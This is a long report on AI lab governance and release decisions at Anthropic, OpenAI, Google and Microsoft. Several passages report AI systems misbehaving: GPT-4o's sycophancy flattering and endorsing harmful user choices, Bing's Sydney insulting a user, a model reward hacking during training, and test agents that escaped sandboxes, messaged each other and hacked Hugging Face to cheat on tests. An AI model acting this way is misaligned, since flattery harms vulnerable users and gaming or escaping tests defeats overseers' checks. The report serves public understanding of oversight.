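### Where the two share offerings stand

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The company had sold them at $83 each, above its initial price range, and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares opened at $111.50, valuing the company at about $2 trillion.

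OpenAI has postponed its own IPO, and the reported reasons differ. In June, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) relayed a report that Altman was holding out for a $1 trillion valuation. In September, Altman called it an "ill-advised moment to go public", according to *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026), whose headline says the markets weren't to blame. *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026) linked the delay to growing alarm about AI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later said the company would be ready to go public in 2027. Meanwhile, it was negotiating to raise about $30 billion at a valuation above $1.4 trillion, partly in case the listing slipped again (*OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*, TechCentral.ie, 2026).

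Anthropic's sale is some evidence that investors will buy shares in a company that talks about slowing down. They paid more than Anthropic had first asked, after reading that safety might hold back its products. But they bought while revenue was growing extremely fast, so nobody knows how they would react if Anthropic gave up a year of growth.

On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to make models safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

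### Investors who are also suppliers

Some of Anthropic's largest investors benefit from its growth both as shareholders and as business partners. Amazon and Google each owned more than $100 billion of its shares at the offering price. They will also receive a combined total of about $221 billion for cloud computing, and Anthropic made 47% of its 2025 revenue through their cloud platforms. The six companies in the private share sale were Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and TSMC, all of which supply chips or computing power.

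A long pause by Anthropic could therefore lower the value of these companies' shares and eventually their sales. Their non-cancellable contracts partly protect them, because Anthropic has to pay even during a pause. Amazon and Google can't vote to end a pause, because their shares don't carry ordinary votes. They could make it harder for Anthropic to get its next contract or investment, but there is no public evidence that either has done this because of a safety decision.

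### What the executives own

Each of Anthropic's seven founders held between 241 million and 245 million shares at the end of September, according to Financial Express, whose count includes some options and unvested awards. At $83 a share, each holding was worth about $20 billion, so a 10% fall in the price would cost each founder about $2 billion on paper. The founders must wait up to a year after the listing to sell.

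The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Each would still have about $4 billion, so their financial interest is smaller but still large. The pledge also gives them an unselfish reason to want a high share price, because the charities would receive more.

Altman, by contrast, told the US Senate in May 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI, and he received none in the 2025 restructuring. OpenAI's non-profit reported paying him $76,001 in 2023. But he has profited from some companies that do business with OpenAI. He was a large shareholder in Reddit when it agreed to supply OpenAI with data in 2024, a deal that OpenAI said its independent directors had approved.

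A chief executive's shares don't appear to be the main reason companies keep scaling. The record doesn't show that OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, owns no shares in the company, has been noticeably more cautious than Anthropic, whose chief executive does own shares. Altman may care about influence, about being first or about the benefits he expects from AI, and he also has to satisfy investors and employees who own shares.

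### Whether anyone is paid for safety

No report of Anthropic's prospectus mentions executive pay that depends on safety results. Dario Amodei received $17.96 million for 2025, mostly in shares and options. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic CEO's $18 Million Pay Was Mostly Stock And Options* reports that executives' 2026 awards depended on their staying at the company and on its share offering taking effect. They have now met the second condition, which rewarded them for taking Anthropic public.

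Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, received $720,250 for 2025. But when the company hired him in 2024, it gave him options to buy 14 million shares at $1.30 each, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. At the offering price, that grant was worth more than $1.1 billion before tax.

SpaceX, which owns xAI, has promised Elon Musk extra shares if its market value reaches $7.5 trillion and it settles a million people on Mars, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei made US$18 million in 2025*. The article mentions no condition about the safety of xAI's models. OpenAI doesn't publish its executives' pay terms.

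A company can reward executives for caution. In May 2024, after hackers had broken into its systems, Microsoft said it would base part of its senior leaders' pay on progress in cybersecurity. AI safety would be harder to measure. A bonus for having few incidents might encourage executives to report fewer of them, so the company would need someone independent to count them.

### Who could order a stop at Anthropic

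Amodei can stop a training run or a release himself. If he refused to, Anthropic's board could overrule or dismiss him. It has seven seats, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust fills four of them.

Anthropic designed the trust to elect a gradually increasing number of directors, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The trustees have no financial interest in the company, and their single Class T share gives them no profits. They can't dismiss Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. They would have to persuade their four directors to dismiss him, or replace those directors with people who would.

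In late October, one of the trust's five seats was empty. Neil Shah, who runs a global health organisation, chairs the trust. The other trustees were Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Bernanke joined in June and Stubbs in October. They are well qualified to supervise a large institution, but none made a career in AI safety. thezvi concluded that the trust looked like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

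The board also has a safety and risk committee. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the committee's members were Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former official in Trump's White House. The trust had elected both.

*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) points out that in early October the trust had filled only three of its four board seats. The other three directors were the two Amodeis and an investors' representative. If the trust's directors had voted for a pause and the other three against it, the empty seat would have left the board tied, and Dario Amodei, as chief executive, would have broken the tie under the rules at the time.

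### The founders' single share

Seven Anthropic founders hold one Class F share through a company called Founder LLC. However many new shares Anthropic issues, this share gives them 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters, including the election of the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose. Public shareholders get the remaining 49.9%, and Anthropic warned them that they generally can't change the outcome of these votes.

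Any four of the founders can decide how to use the share, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. If they can't reach a majority, its votes are split in the same proportion as those of the public's shares. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the share disappears once Founder LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

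Before Anthropic published its prospectus, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* cited two people who said the plan to give founders supervoting power was meant to help protect them from outside shareholders. That protection makes it easier for the founders to accept a costly delay, and equally to reject a delay that shareholders want.

The Class F share can't outvote the trust in the election of the trust's own directors. But by thezvi's reading of the prospectus, the founders can still overrule the trust with enough support from employees, who will receive special Class E shares for certain votes. He doesn't say how large a majority the founders would need.

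Fortune had described a different route in June, reporting that a supermajority of investors could end the trust. loops found no such power in the company's charter as of October and presumed it was in the trust's agreement, which isn't public. Outsiders can therefore establish that the trust's power has limits, but not how hard it would be to remove that power in a dispute.

### Control by one founder at Meta

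Most of Mark Zuckerberg's shares in Meta carry ten votes each, so he controls roughly 60% of the votes while owning a much smaller part of the company. That is enough to elect the whole board by himself. Meta has no equivalent of Anthropic's trust, so if he wants to release a model, the directors who might object depend on his votes to keep their seats.

His control didn't prevent Meta from delaying its Muse agent, and it probably made the delay easier, since investors couldn't threaten to replace him. But Meta also shows the danger of protecting a founder from investors, because some of them asked for more caution than he wanted. Shareholders tried for years to raise children's safety at Meta's annual meetings, and the company resisted them (Wang, Kerber and Dastin, 2026, *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*). The $18 billion settlement was over the same subject.

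Anthropic has divided power more widely, among seven founders and a trust. How much this helps depends on whether they ever disagree. The seven founders have stayed together since they left OpenAI, so it is hard to imagine four of them voting against Amodei, at least over a single launch.

### Who could order a stop at OpenAI

The OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors of OpenAI's business and can remove them. Under OpenAI's October 2025 agreement with California's attorney general, the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group has no power to halt a release.

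Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chaired the committee at the time of the agreement. He sat on the foundation's board but was only an observer on the business's board. The foundation's other directors sat on both boards, so most of the people supervising the business also ran it.

The foundation also has an interest in continued scaling. OpenAI valued the foundation's shares at about $130 billion in October 2025, and the foundation plans to spend this wealth on charitable work. A decision that lowered the share price would leave it with less to give away, so even a director who considered only the mission could see that decision as a loss.

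### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, the six-person non-profit board that controlled OpenAI used its strongest power and dismissed Altman as chief executive. The four members who made the decision were chief scientist Sutskever and three outside directors, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. They also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned the same day.

The board's announcement said Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications" with the directors, which had made it harder for them to do their job. It gave no examples. OpenAI's chief operating officer told staff the next day that the decision had nothing to do with the company's safety practices. Emmett Shear, whom the board appointed interim chief executive that weekend, also wrote that the directors had not dismissed Altman over a specific disagreement about safety.

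Sutskever gave more detail in an October 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He had written a 52-page memo for the three outside directors, accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Most of his evidence had come from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. He had thought about removing Altman for at least a year. His testimony supports the board's statement that the dispute was about honesty, although he admitted relying heavily on one person's account.

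Safety did play some part. Toner said in a May 2024 podcast interview that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and that the directors had learned about ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. A complaint about candour can also be a complaint about safety, because a board can't stop a release it doesn't know about.

The law firm WilmerHale, which OpenAI hired to investigate Altman's dismissal, reached a different conclusion. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, the firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that the board had acted within its powers, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI never published the full report.

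### How the decision came undone

OpenAI's directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman but little other power. They hadn't warned Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion and supplied OpenAI's computing power. On Monday 20 November, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at the company.

The same day, most of OpenAI's staff signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. More than 700 of about 770 employees soon signed it. The letter said Microsoft had promised all of them jobs. Sutskever also signed, and wrote publicly that he regretted his part in the board's actions. He later testified that he hadn't expected employees to cheer the dismissal, but hadn't expected them to feel strongly about it either.

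He testified that the directors also discussed merging with Anthropic, whose leaders would have run the combined company. The merger did not happen. Late on 21 November, OpenAI announced an agreement for Altman to return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and two new directors joined him: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary.

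The four directors were trying to replace a chief executive, which is much harder than halting one model. A board that ordered a two-month delay and explained why might not have provoked a revolt. But the crisis showed that a board can lose even when nobody disputes its authority, because staff and computing power can go elsewhere.

### Whether the employees were protecting their shares

When the board dismissed Altman, OpenAI was preparing a tender offer in which employees could sell shares to investors. Thrive Capital was to lead the purchase, which valued the company at about $86 billion, roughly three times its valuation earlier in the year. The dismissal put the sale in doubt. Altman's return allowed it to go ahead, and employees sold their shares at that valuation in early 2024.

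The employees had a financial reason to want Altman back, but the letter isn't good evidence of how much this mattered, because they had several other reasons to sign. The board hadn't explained itself, many employees liked Altman, and they could see their employer falling apart over a weekend. Some may have signed because nearly everyone around them had.

Microsoft's offer makes it harder to tell whether employees backed Altman for the money. Its chief technology officer said it would match the pay of any who joined, so they risked less by threatening to leave than they would have in an ordinary dispute. But they still had a reason to prefer Altman's return to a new job, because a share sale was about to pay them cash, while Microsoft had only made a promise. Sutskever also owned OpenAI equity and still voted to dismiss Altman, so holding shares didn't determine what everyone did.

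The strongest reason to think that money mattered is that it could influence even employees who weren't greedy. An employee who was undecided about Altman had to weigh a large payment against a decision the board hadn't explained. If the directors had accused him of hiding a specific danger, more staff might have been willing to give up the sale, but they would still have had to believe an accusation that the board might not have been free to document.

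If thezvi is right, Anthropic employees will have a formal vote in such a dispute and can join the founders in overruling the trust. He says their voting power will depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity. The employees with the most votes will therefore have promised to give away some of the money that a pause would put at risk. But many of them will also have chosen to work for the founders the trust was trying to overrule.

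## Releases that went ahead despite internal objections

Most disputes over a product's safety never reach a company's board. Outsiders learn about them when employees talk to reporters, when witnesses testify in a lawsuit, or when a company explains its own mistake. The best-known disputes at Google, Microsoft and OpenAI became public in these ways, and in nearly all of them the company went ahead with the release.

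### Google's Bard

Google asked employees to try Bard, its answer to ChatGPT, shortly before releasing it in March 2023. One called the chatbot "a pathological liar". Another wrote that when asked how to land a plane, it regularly gave advice that would lead to a crash, and a third said its answers about scuba diving would probably get someone seriously hurt or killed. Bloomberg's report on the launch, republished in Insurance Journal as *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), drew on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former workers.

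In February an employee urged colleagues in an internal message group not to launch Bard, calling it "worse than useless". Nearly 7,000 people viewed the note, and many agreed. Staff who reviewed products against Google's AI principles objected more formally, in a risk evaluation that said Bard wasn't ready because it could cause harm. Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, overruled the evaluation, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg.

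Gennai says the decision wasn't hers alone. By her account, she added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed it to senior leaders in product, research and business, who chose a limited "experimental" launch with stronger safeguards and disclaimers. Both accounts could be true, since she may have rejected her staff's conclusion while passing on their reasons, and in both the reviewers had only an advisory role.

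The evidence of competitive pressure at Google is unusually direct. Its leaders declared a "code red" in December 2022, after ChatGPT appeared, and employees said the leaders then became willing to take more risk. That month Gennai told the reviewers that some compromises might be necessary to release products faster. She said products still had to score 100% on child safety, but "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough for fairness, Google's term for reducing bias.

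Google replied that responsible AI remained a top priority. Some employees thought Google had done enough testing and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots. Others had long felt that ethics commitments slowed Google down, and believed that public feedback would improve the technology faster. Insurance Journal doesn't report that Bard's advice injured anyone. The testers were right that Bard gave dangerous answers, but we can't tell from that how many people would have acted on them.

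### The Bing test in India

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint committee, the Deployment Safety Board, to review powerful models. Microsoft has written that the two companies set up the board's procedures in 2021, and that certain capabilities trigger a review before a model is first released or used in another product.

Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, said such procedures rarely seemed to slow anything down. In a New York Times article republished by NZ Herald, he gave the example of a new version of Bing that Microsoft quietly began testing in India in 2022. Some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI hadn't yet released. Kokotajlo said he was told that Microsoft hadn't obtained the board's approval. He said the board learned of the test from reports of Bing behaving strangely, then did nothing to stop a wider release.

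On 23 November 2022, a user in India complained on Microsoft's public support forum that a chatbot named Sydney had told him "you are irrelevant and doomed". Fortune (2023) couldn't confirm that the exchange was genuine, but it resembled what other people saw after Bing's chatbot launched in February 2023. Microsoft said at the time that Sydney was an old codename for a chat feature based on earlier models, which it had been testing in India since late 2020.

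Microsoft at first denied Kokotajlo's account. Its spokesman, Frank Shaw, said the tests in India had used no OpenAI models, and that a predecessor of the safety board had approved the first release of GPT-4 technology in early 2023. After The New York Times published its article, Microsoft reversed the denial and said Bing had run small tests with an early version of the model that became GPT-4. The newspaper updated the article. The safety board hadn't reviewed the tests beforehand, but approved them later.

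Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that OpenAI's outside directors learned about the missed approval by chance. An employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting in which nobody had mentioned it.

None of these accounts identifies who at Microsoft decided to start without approval, or why. Competition is a plausible reason for the Indian test, but the evidence for it concerns the public launch a few months later. Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said then that he wanted people to know "we made them dance", meaning Google. OpenAI had warned Microsoft about launching too early, according to a report relayed in IBTimes UK's *Microsoft ignored OpenAI's warning about launching unfinished Bing Chat service*. Within the first week, testers found that Bing gave bad answers in long conversations, and Microsoft limited testers to five messages per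 chat and 50 per day.

NYU Stern's *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* quotes Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, defending public testing: "You have to get it out and test it with people." But testing only improves a product if the company acts on what users report. The Indian user complained more than two months before the launch, and Bing still launched with what looks like the same fault. Semafor noted that Microsoft didn't initially disclose the Indian test, so outsiders couldn't ask what it had learned.

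OpenAI may also have bypassed the board. Murati, its former chief technology officer, testified in Musk's lawsuit that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the board's review. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she answered "no", according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. Musk's lawyer argued that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo, an improved version of GPT-4, without a safety review, Piedmont Exedra reported. The jury rejected Musk's claims against OpenAI in May 2026, according to The Information, but the verdict doesn't show whether the jurors believed Murati.

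### A week to test GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model that handles speech and images as well as text, on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. In July, The Washington Post reported that safety staff had felt pressured to rush a new set of tests for catastrophic risks to meet a launch date OpenAI's leaders had already set. The company had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began, and one person told the newspaper, "We basically failed at the process."

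A member of OpenAI's Preparedness team, which ran the tests, gave a milder account, saying that one week had been enough to complete them but that the schedule was "squeezed" and the company was rethinking its approach. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company hadn't cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

In September 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had wanted to launch GPT-4o before Google's conference, and that safety staff worked 20-hour days and had no time to check their results. Those results were incomplete but suggested that the model was safe enough. The newspaper's sources said a later analysis found GPT-4o more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standards allowed. OpenAI's published system card rated persuasion as a borderline "medium" risk, and its rules at the time permitted the release of a medium-risk model.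 If that rating is right, OpenAI didn't release a model it should have withheld, but it launched GPT-4o before its staff could be sure of that.

### From months of testing to days

OpenAI apparently rushed the testing of later models as well as GPT-4o. The Financial Times reported in April 2025, citing eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing, that employees and outside groups had only days to examine its newest models. A person who tested GPT-4 before its release in 2023 said they had six months. Some testers of o3, a reasoning model OpenAI was about to release, had less than a week.

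One tester who wanted more time said that some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. Others pointed out that OpenAI often tested an earlier version of a model and then released an updated one. METR, which examined o3 before its release, also wrote that it had relatively little time and tried only simple ways of drawing out the model's abilities.

OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said the company balanced speed and thoroughness well. OpenAI also said it had automated many tests and that the versions it tested were basically the same as those it released.

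Automation can explain part of the reduction. A computer can rerun and grade thousands of questions overnight, which once took people weeks. But automated testing mostly finds problems that somebody has already thought to look for, and it doesn't replace an expert who spends two months trying to get a model to do something new.

The newspaper's sources blamed competition. One person said that OpenAI wanted to release its models faster because of demand, and called this "reckless". The sources were unnamed, but they were describing their own work, so their account is better evidence than a guess based on launch dates.

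### The update that flattered users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably sycophantic, or too eager to please. It praised bad ideas, endorsed people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. One widely shared screenshot showed it congratulating a user who claimed to have stopped taking psychiatric medication. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what went wrong, and is the most detailed account a frontier company has given of releasing something its own testers had doubts about.

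The problem began in reinforcement learning, where several reward signals score a model's answers on qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. In this update, OpenAI added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. A thumbs-down often identifies a bad answer, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI initially assessed that this and other changes had each looked useful alone, but together weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check.

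OpenAI then examined the update in several ways:

- Automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good.
- Safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. None of the tests for release measured sycophancy.
- Experienced staff talked to the model for long periods, which OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Some said that it "felt" slightly off, and some were worried about its tone and style.
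- In an A/B test, a small number of users received the new version so that OpenAI could compare their reactions with those of other users. They seemed to like it.

OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance. But it hadn't asked its hands-on testers to look specifically for sycophancy, and the research wasn't yet part of the release process. The testers noticed that something was wrong but didn't identify what.

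OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good scores "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because users had responded well, and later described the decision as "the wrong call". OpenAI doesn't name the person who decided.

The New York Times reported in November 2025 that users who received the flattering version were more likely to return to ChatGPT daily. The team responsible for the model's behaviour had warned that this version was too eager to keep conversations going. If the newspaper is right, the update's worst fault also improved one of the company's main measures of success. OpenAI's account lists usage patterns among the things the company measures, but attributes the decision to release the update to users' approval.

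Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B tests over the people who had used the model. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, gave a more sympathetic account, noting that models often seem strange during development and that testers can talk themselves into believing a model is good or bad. OpenAI had perhaps hundreds of measurements, and nearly all of them supported a launch. Even so, it could have delayed for a few days and asked the testers to find out what was bothering them.

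Staff gave other explanations. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes Aidan McLaughlin, who worked on the model, as saying it had launched with a system message (standing instructions the model receives before each conversation) that had unintended effects. Joanne Jang, the head of model behaviour, said the company hadn't used enough "nuance" when it incorporated user feedback. Both explanations fit OpenAI's account that several small causes added up.

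### The rollback and the new rules

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from users' reactions that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the system message late that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI found and corrected the mistake in less than a week, as iterative deployment is meant to allow, but millions of people used the flattering version in the meantime.

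OpenAI then promised to consider blocking launches over hallucination (inventing facts), deception, unreliability or personality problems, even if the evidence came from testers' impressions and A/B tests looked good. It also added tests for sycophancy and planned to let volunteers try some updates early.

This made testers' unease a formal part of the release decision, which it hadn't been in April. But an executive who likes an update's results can still decide that the testers' doubts aren't serious enough to stop the release.

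### Harm to users

The New York Times counted nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. The April update was available for only a few days, so it probably didn't cause most of these crises. The count also doesn't show how many of these people would have become ill without the chatbot.

The best-known case began before the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI in August, claiming that it had designed GPT-4o to encourage dependence and had cut short the model's safety testing in 2024 to launch ahead of Google. OpenAI denies responsibility and says ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. In November, seven more lawsuits alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-4o despite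 internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. These are plaintiffs' claims, but they concern the model's whole design, not just the withdrawn update.

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users at the time, that is roughly 560,000 and 1.2 million people. Many would have had these problems without ChatGPT. But at this scale a small change in tone can be a safety problem, because a flattering answer that most people would ignore reaches many who are ill.

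Zuckerberg's argument that customers punish badly aligned AI doesn't fit this case well. Users liked the flattering version in the A/B test. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a newer model in August 2025, so many users complained that the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

### The dispute over adult mode

In an August 2025 interview, Altman cited OpenAI's decision not to put a "sex bot avatar" in ChatGPT as an example of forgoing growth to do the right thing. Two months later, he announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December. His reason was that OpenAI should treat adults like adults, and he said it had reduced the serious mental health risks.

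In March 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's council of outside experts on well-being, set up in October, had strongly objected to the plan at a meeting in January. They worried that users would become emotionally dependent and that children would get access, and one adviser warned that OpenAI might create a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI's system for guessing users' ages had at one point mistaken about 12% of minors for adults. Staff objected too, including an executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January for reasons it says were unrelated.

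OpenAI had already moved the launch of adult mode from December 2025 to early 2026. In March, OpenAI postponed it again, saying it wanted to work on things that mattered to more users. Later that month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved adult mode indefinitely after concerns from staff and investors. The company said it wanted to study the long-term effects of sexual conversations and emotional attachment before making a decision.

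The objectors got the result they wanted, at least for now, but it's hard to say how much they contributed to it. OpenAI was also dropping other side projects that month, and an age check that fails for one child in eight would have been a legal risk whatever the advisers thought. Competition may also have influenced the original plan, since xAI had released a flirtatious animated companion in July 2025 and OpenAI wanted more people to use ChatGPT. But this is an inference, because the reason Altman gave was adults' freedom.

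### What failed in each case

These disputes had different causes, although critics often describe all of them as companies ignoring their safety staff.

| Case | What happened to the concern | Evidence that competition was a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Bard, 2023 | Reviewers advised against launch, and leaders went ahead | Strong: staff describe a "code red" and lower thresholds |
| Bing test in India, 2022 | Microsoft began before the safety board's review | Inferred from the later public launch |
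| GPT-4o launch, 2024 | Staff had about a week for the catastrophic-risk tests | Unnamed sources say executives wanted to launch before Google's event |
| Shorter testing, 2025 | Testers had days instead of months | Unnamed testers blame competition |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | User tests outweighed testers' unease | Inferred: OpenAI cites users' approval |
| Adult mode, 2025–26 | Advisers and staff objected, and OpenAI shelved the product | Inferred |

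Bard is the clearest example of leaders overruling a warning from reviewers who had examined the product. The result might have been different if the reviewers had been able to veto the release or appeal to someone outside the product teams.

A fixed minimum testing period would have been more useful than a veto for GPT-4o's launch in 2024. It would have given staff more time, whereas a reviewer with a week of incomplete results may have no grounds for a veto. Outsiders could also have checked whether the company had met the minimum more easily than they could have assessed reviewers' judgement.

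Before the April 2025 update, someone at OpenAI considered the testers' unease and launched anyway. No one was responsible for measuring sycophancy before a release or for stopping an update because of it, even though the company had discussed the risk for some time. Similarly, none of the 7,000 people who saw the note about Bard gained the power to act on it, though many agreed with it. In India, by contrast, Microsoft started the test without the board that was responsible for reviewing models.

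The evidence that competition influenced these releases is strongest for Google, where leaders changed their rules in response to a rival, and reasonably good for OpenAI's shortened tests. The documented motive for the flattering update is that users liked it, which is a commercial motive that a company without rivals would also have. The clearest internal statement about rivals came six months later, in October 2025. The New York Times reported that the head of ChatGPT told staff in a memo that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that its safer new model wasn't connecting with users. The memo linked to a goal of raising daily use by 5% before the end of the year.

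When a launch goes well, internal objections to it rarely become public, so this sample leans towards launches that went badly. A tester who predicted harm that never came has little reason to call a reporter, and the company has no reason to publish the argument. Some harmful launches stay hidden too, because nobody traces the damage to a model, but a visible failure makes reporters look for memos that predicted it. The dispute over Bard might have stayed private if nobody had talked to Bloomberg. Google renamed Bard Gemini in 2024 and kept improving it, and people would probably remember its launch only as a clumsy start.

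## Releases and training runs that companies stopped

Most of what outsiders know about cancelled launches comes from the companies that cancelled them, because reporters have little to investigate when a model is never released. Anthropic wrote in March 2023 that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, because it didn't want to speed up AI progress by showing what the model could do. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and Anthropic released Claude the following March, explaining that the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed. Anthropic may have given up the chance to launch the first hugely popular chatbot, though nobody can know whether Claude would have become one.

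In April 2026 Anthropic said it would not release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because of cybersecurity concerns, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic says it hit the brakes on AI testing following autonomous hacks*. Selected organisations still got access.

### Anthropic's stops before the summer

Anthropic had already discarded three days of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning after staff saw signs of reward hacking in February. Reward hacking is when a model finds ways to earn rewards without doing the assigned task. The model was addressing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that had no reviewer, and adding excessive disclaimers to score well on honesty. Anthropic changed the tasks that had taught the model these habits and resumed training from an earlier copy. It disclosed this six months later in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

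A larger stop followed in April, when Anthropic froze all changes to its production reinforcement learning environments for about a month. These environments are practice tasks with automatic scoring, and Anthropic had been building new ones faster than it could check them. It had also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which may teach a model to hide how it really reasons. During the freeze, staff flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as reward hacking or broken tasks, and put them back only after fixing them.

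The security team led a second effort that month because it thought Anthropic's exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Teams could return to their earlier work once they met set criteria, and most had done so by early summer. Anthropic doesn't estimate the financial effect, but reassigning that many engineers and going without most new features for several months is a real disadvantage for a company competing for customers.

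To see what the checking might have prevented, Anthropic trained a model on 80 flawed environments. In cybersecurity simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems to get a better score. Anthropic's public models did nothing as severe in the same simulations. Anthropic ran the experiment itself, and another AI model simulated the results of every action, but the experiment gives some reason to think the freeze was useful.

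However, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the automated monitors as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer. Anthropic had also paid too little attention to cybersecurity tests, especially those run by outside organisations, and its models caused trouble in such tests in the summer.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In late May, an internal team at OpenAI noticed an agent leaving messages for other agents on a message board and reaching the internet, neither of which it was supposed to be able to do. OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July after agents overloaded one of its internal services. The leaders handling it didn't know about the message board or understand its significance, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The security team made repairs, and cybersecurity testing resumed.

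Within days, agents taking one of these tests had broken into Hugging Face. They were looking for ways to cheat, mostly on problems that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. An OpenAI security alert led staff to the agents on 19 July, and the next day staff connected the agents to the attack. The agents had also hacked four other services, which OpenAI didn't name, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

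OpenAI's staff saw an important warning sign more than six weeks before the attack, but the tests continued. Google's leaders read the reviewers' objections to Bard and went ahead anyway, whereas the people in charge at OpenAI apparently never got the information. A right to veto the tests would have helped only if someone who held it had also seen the evidence.

### OpenAI's first pause

OpenAI first stopped using its frontier models for research tasks in which they could run code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed the remaining work case by case. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks. OpenAI delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, and on 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experiments.

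OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists the company's conditions for resuming: stronger barriers between the models and the internet, wider monitoring, and better evidence that the models behaved as intended. In the meantime, OpenAI continued smaller training runs, partly to produce that evidence, and moved safety and alignment work to the more secure systems first. It wrote that the changes had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but the only figure it gave was the 20% computing overhead for monitoring.

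### The delay of Astra

The stop that began on 7 August had a separate cause, which was that Astra might be rated Critical. Astra had taken no part in the attack. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this may be the first public example of a frontier company slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability. But OpenAI said it would eventually release Astra, so it was deciding only when and how to launch it.

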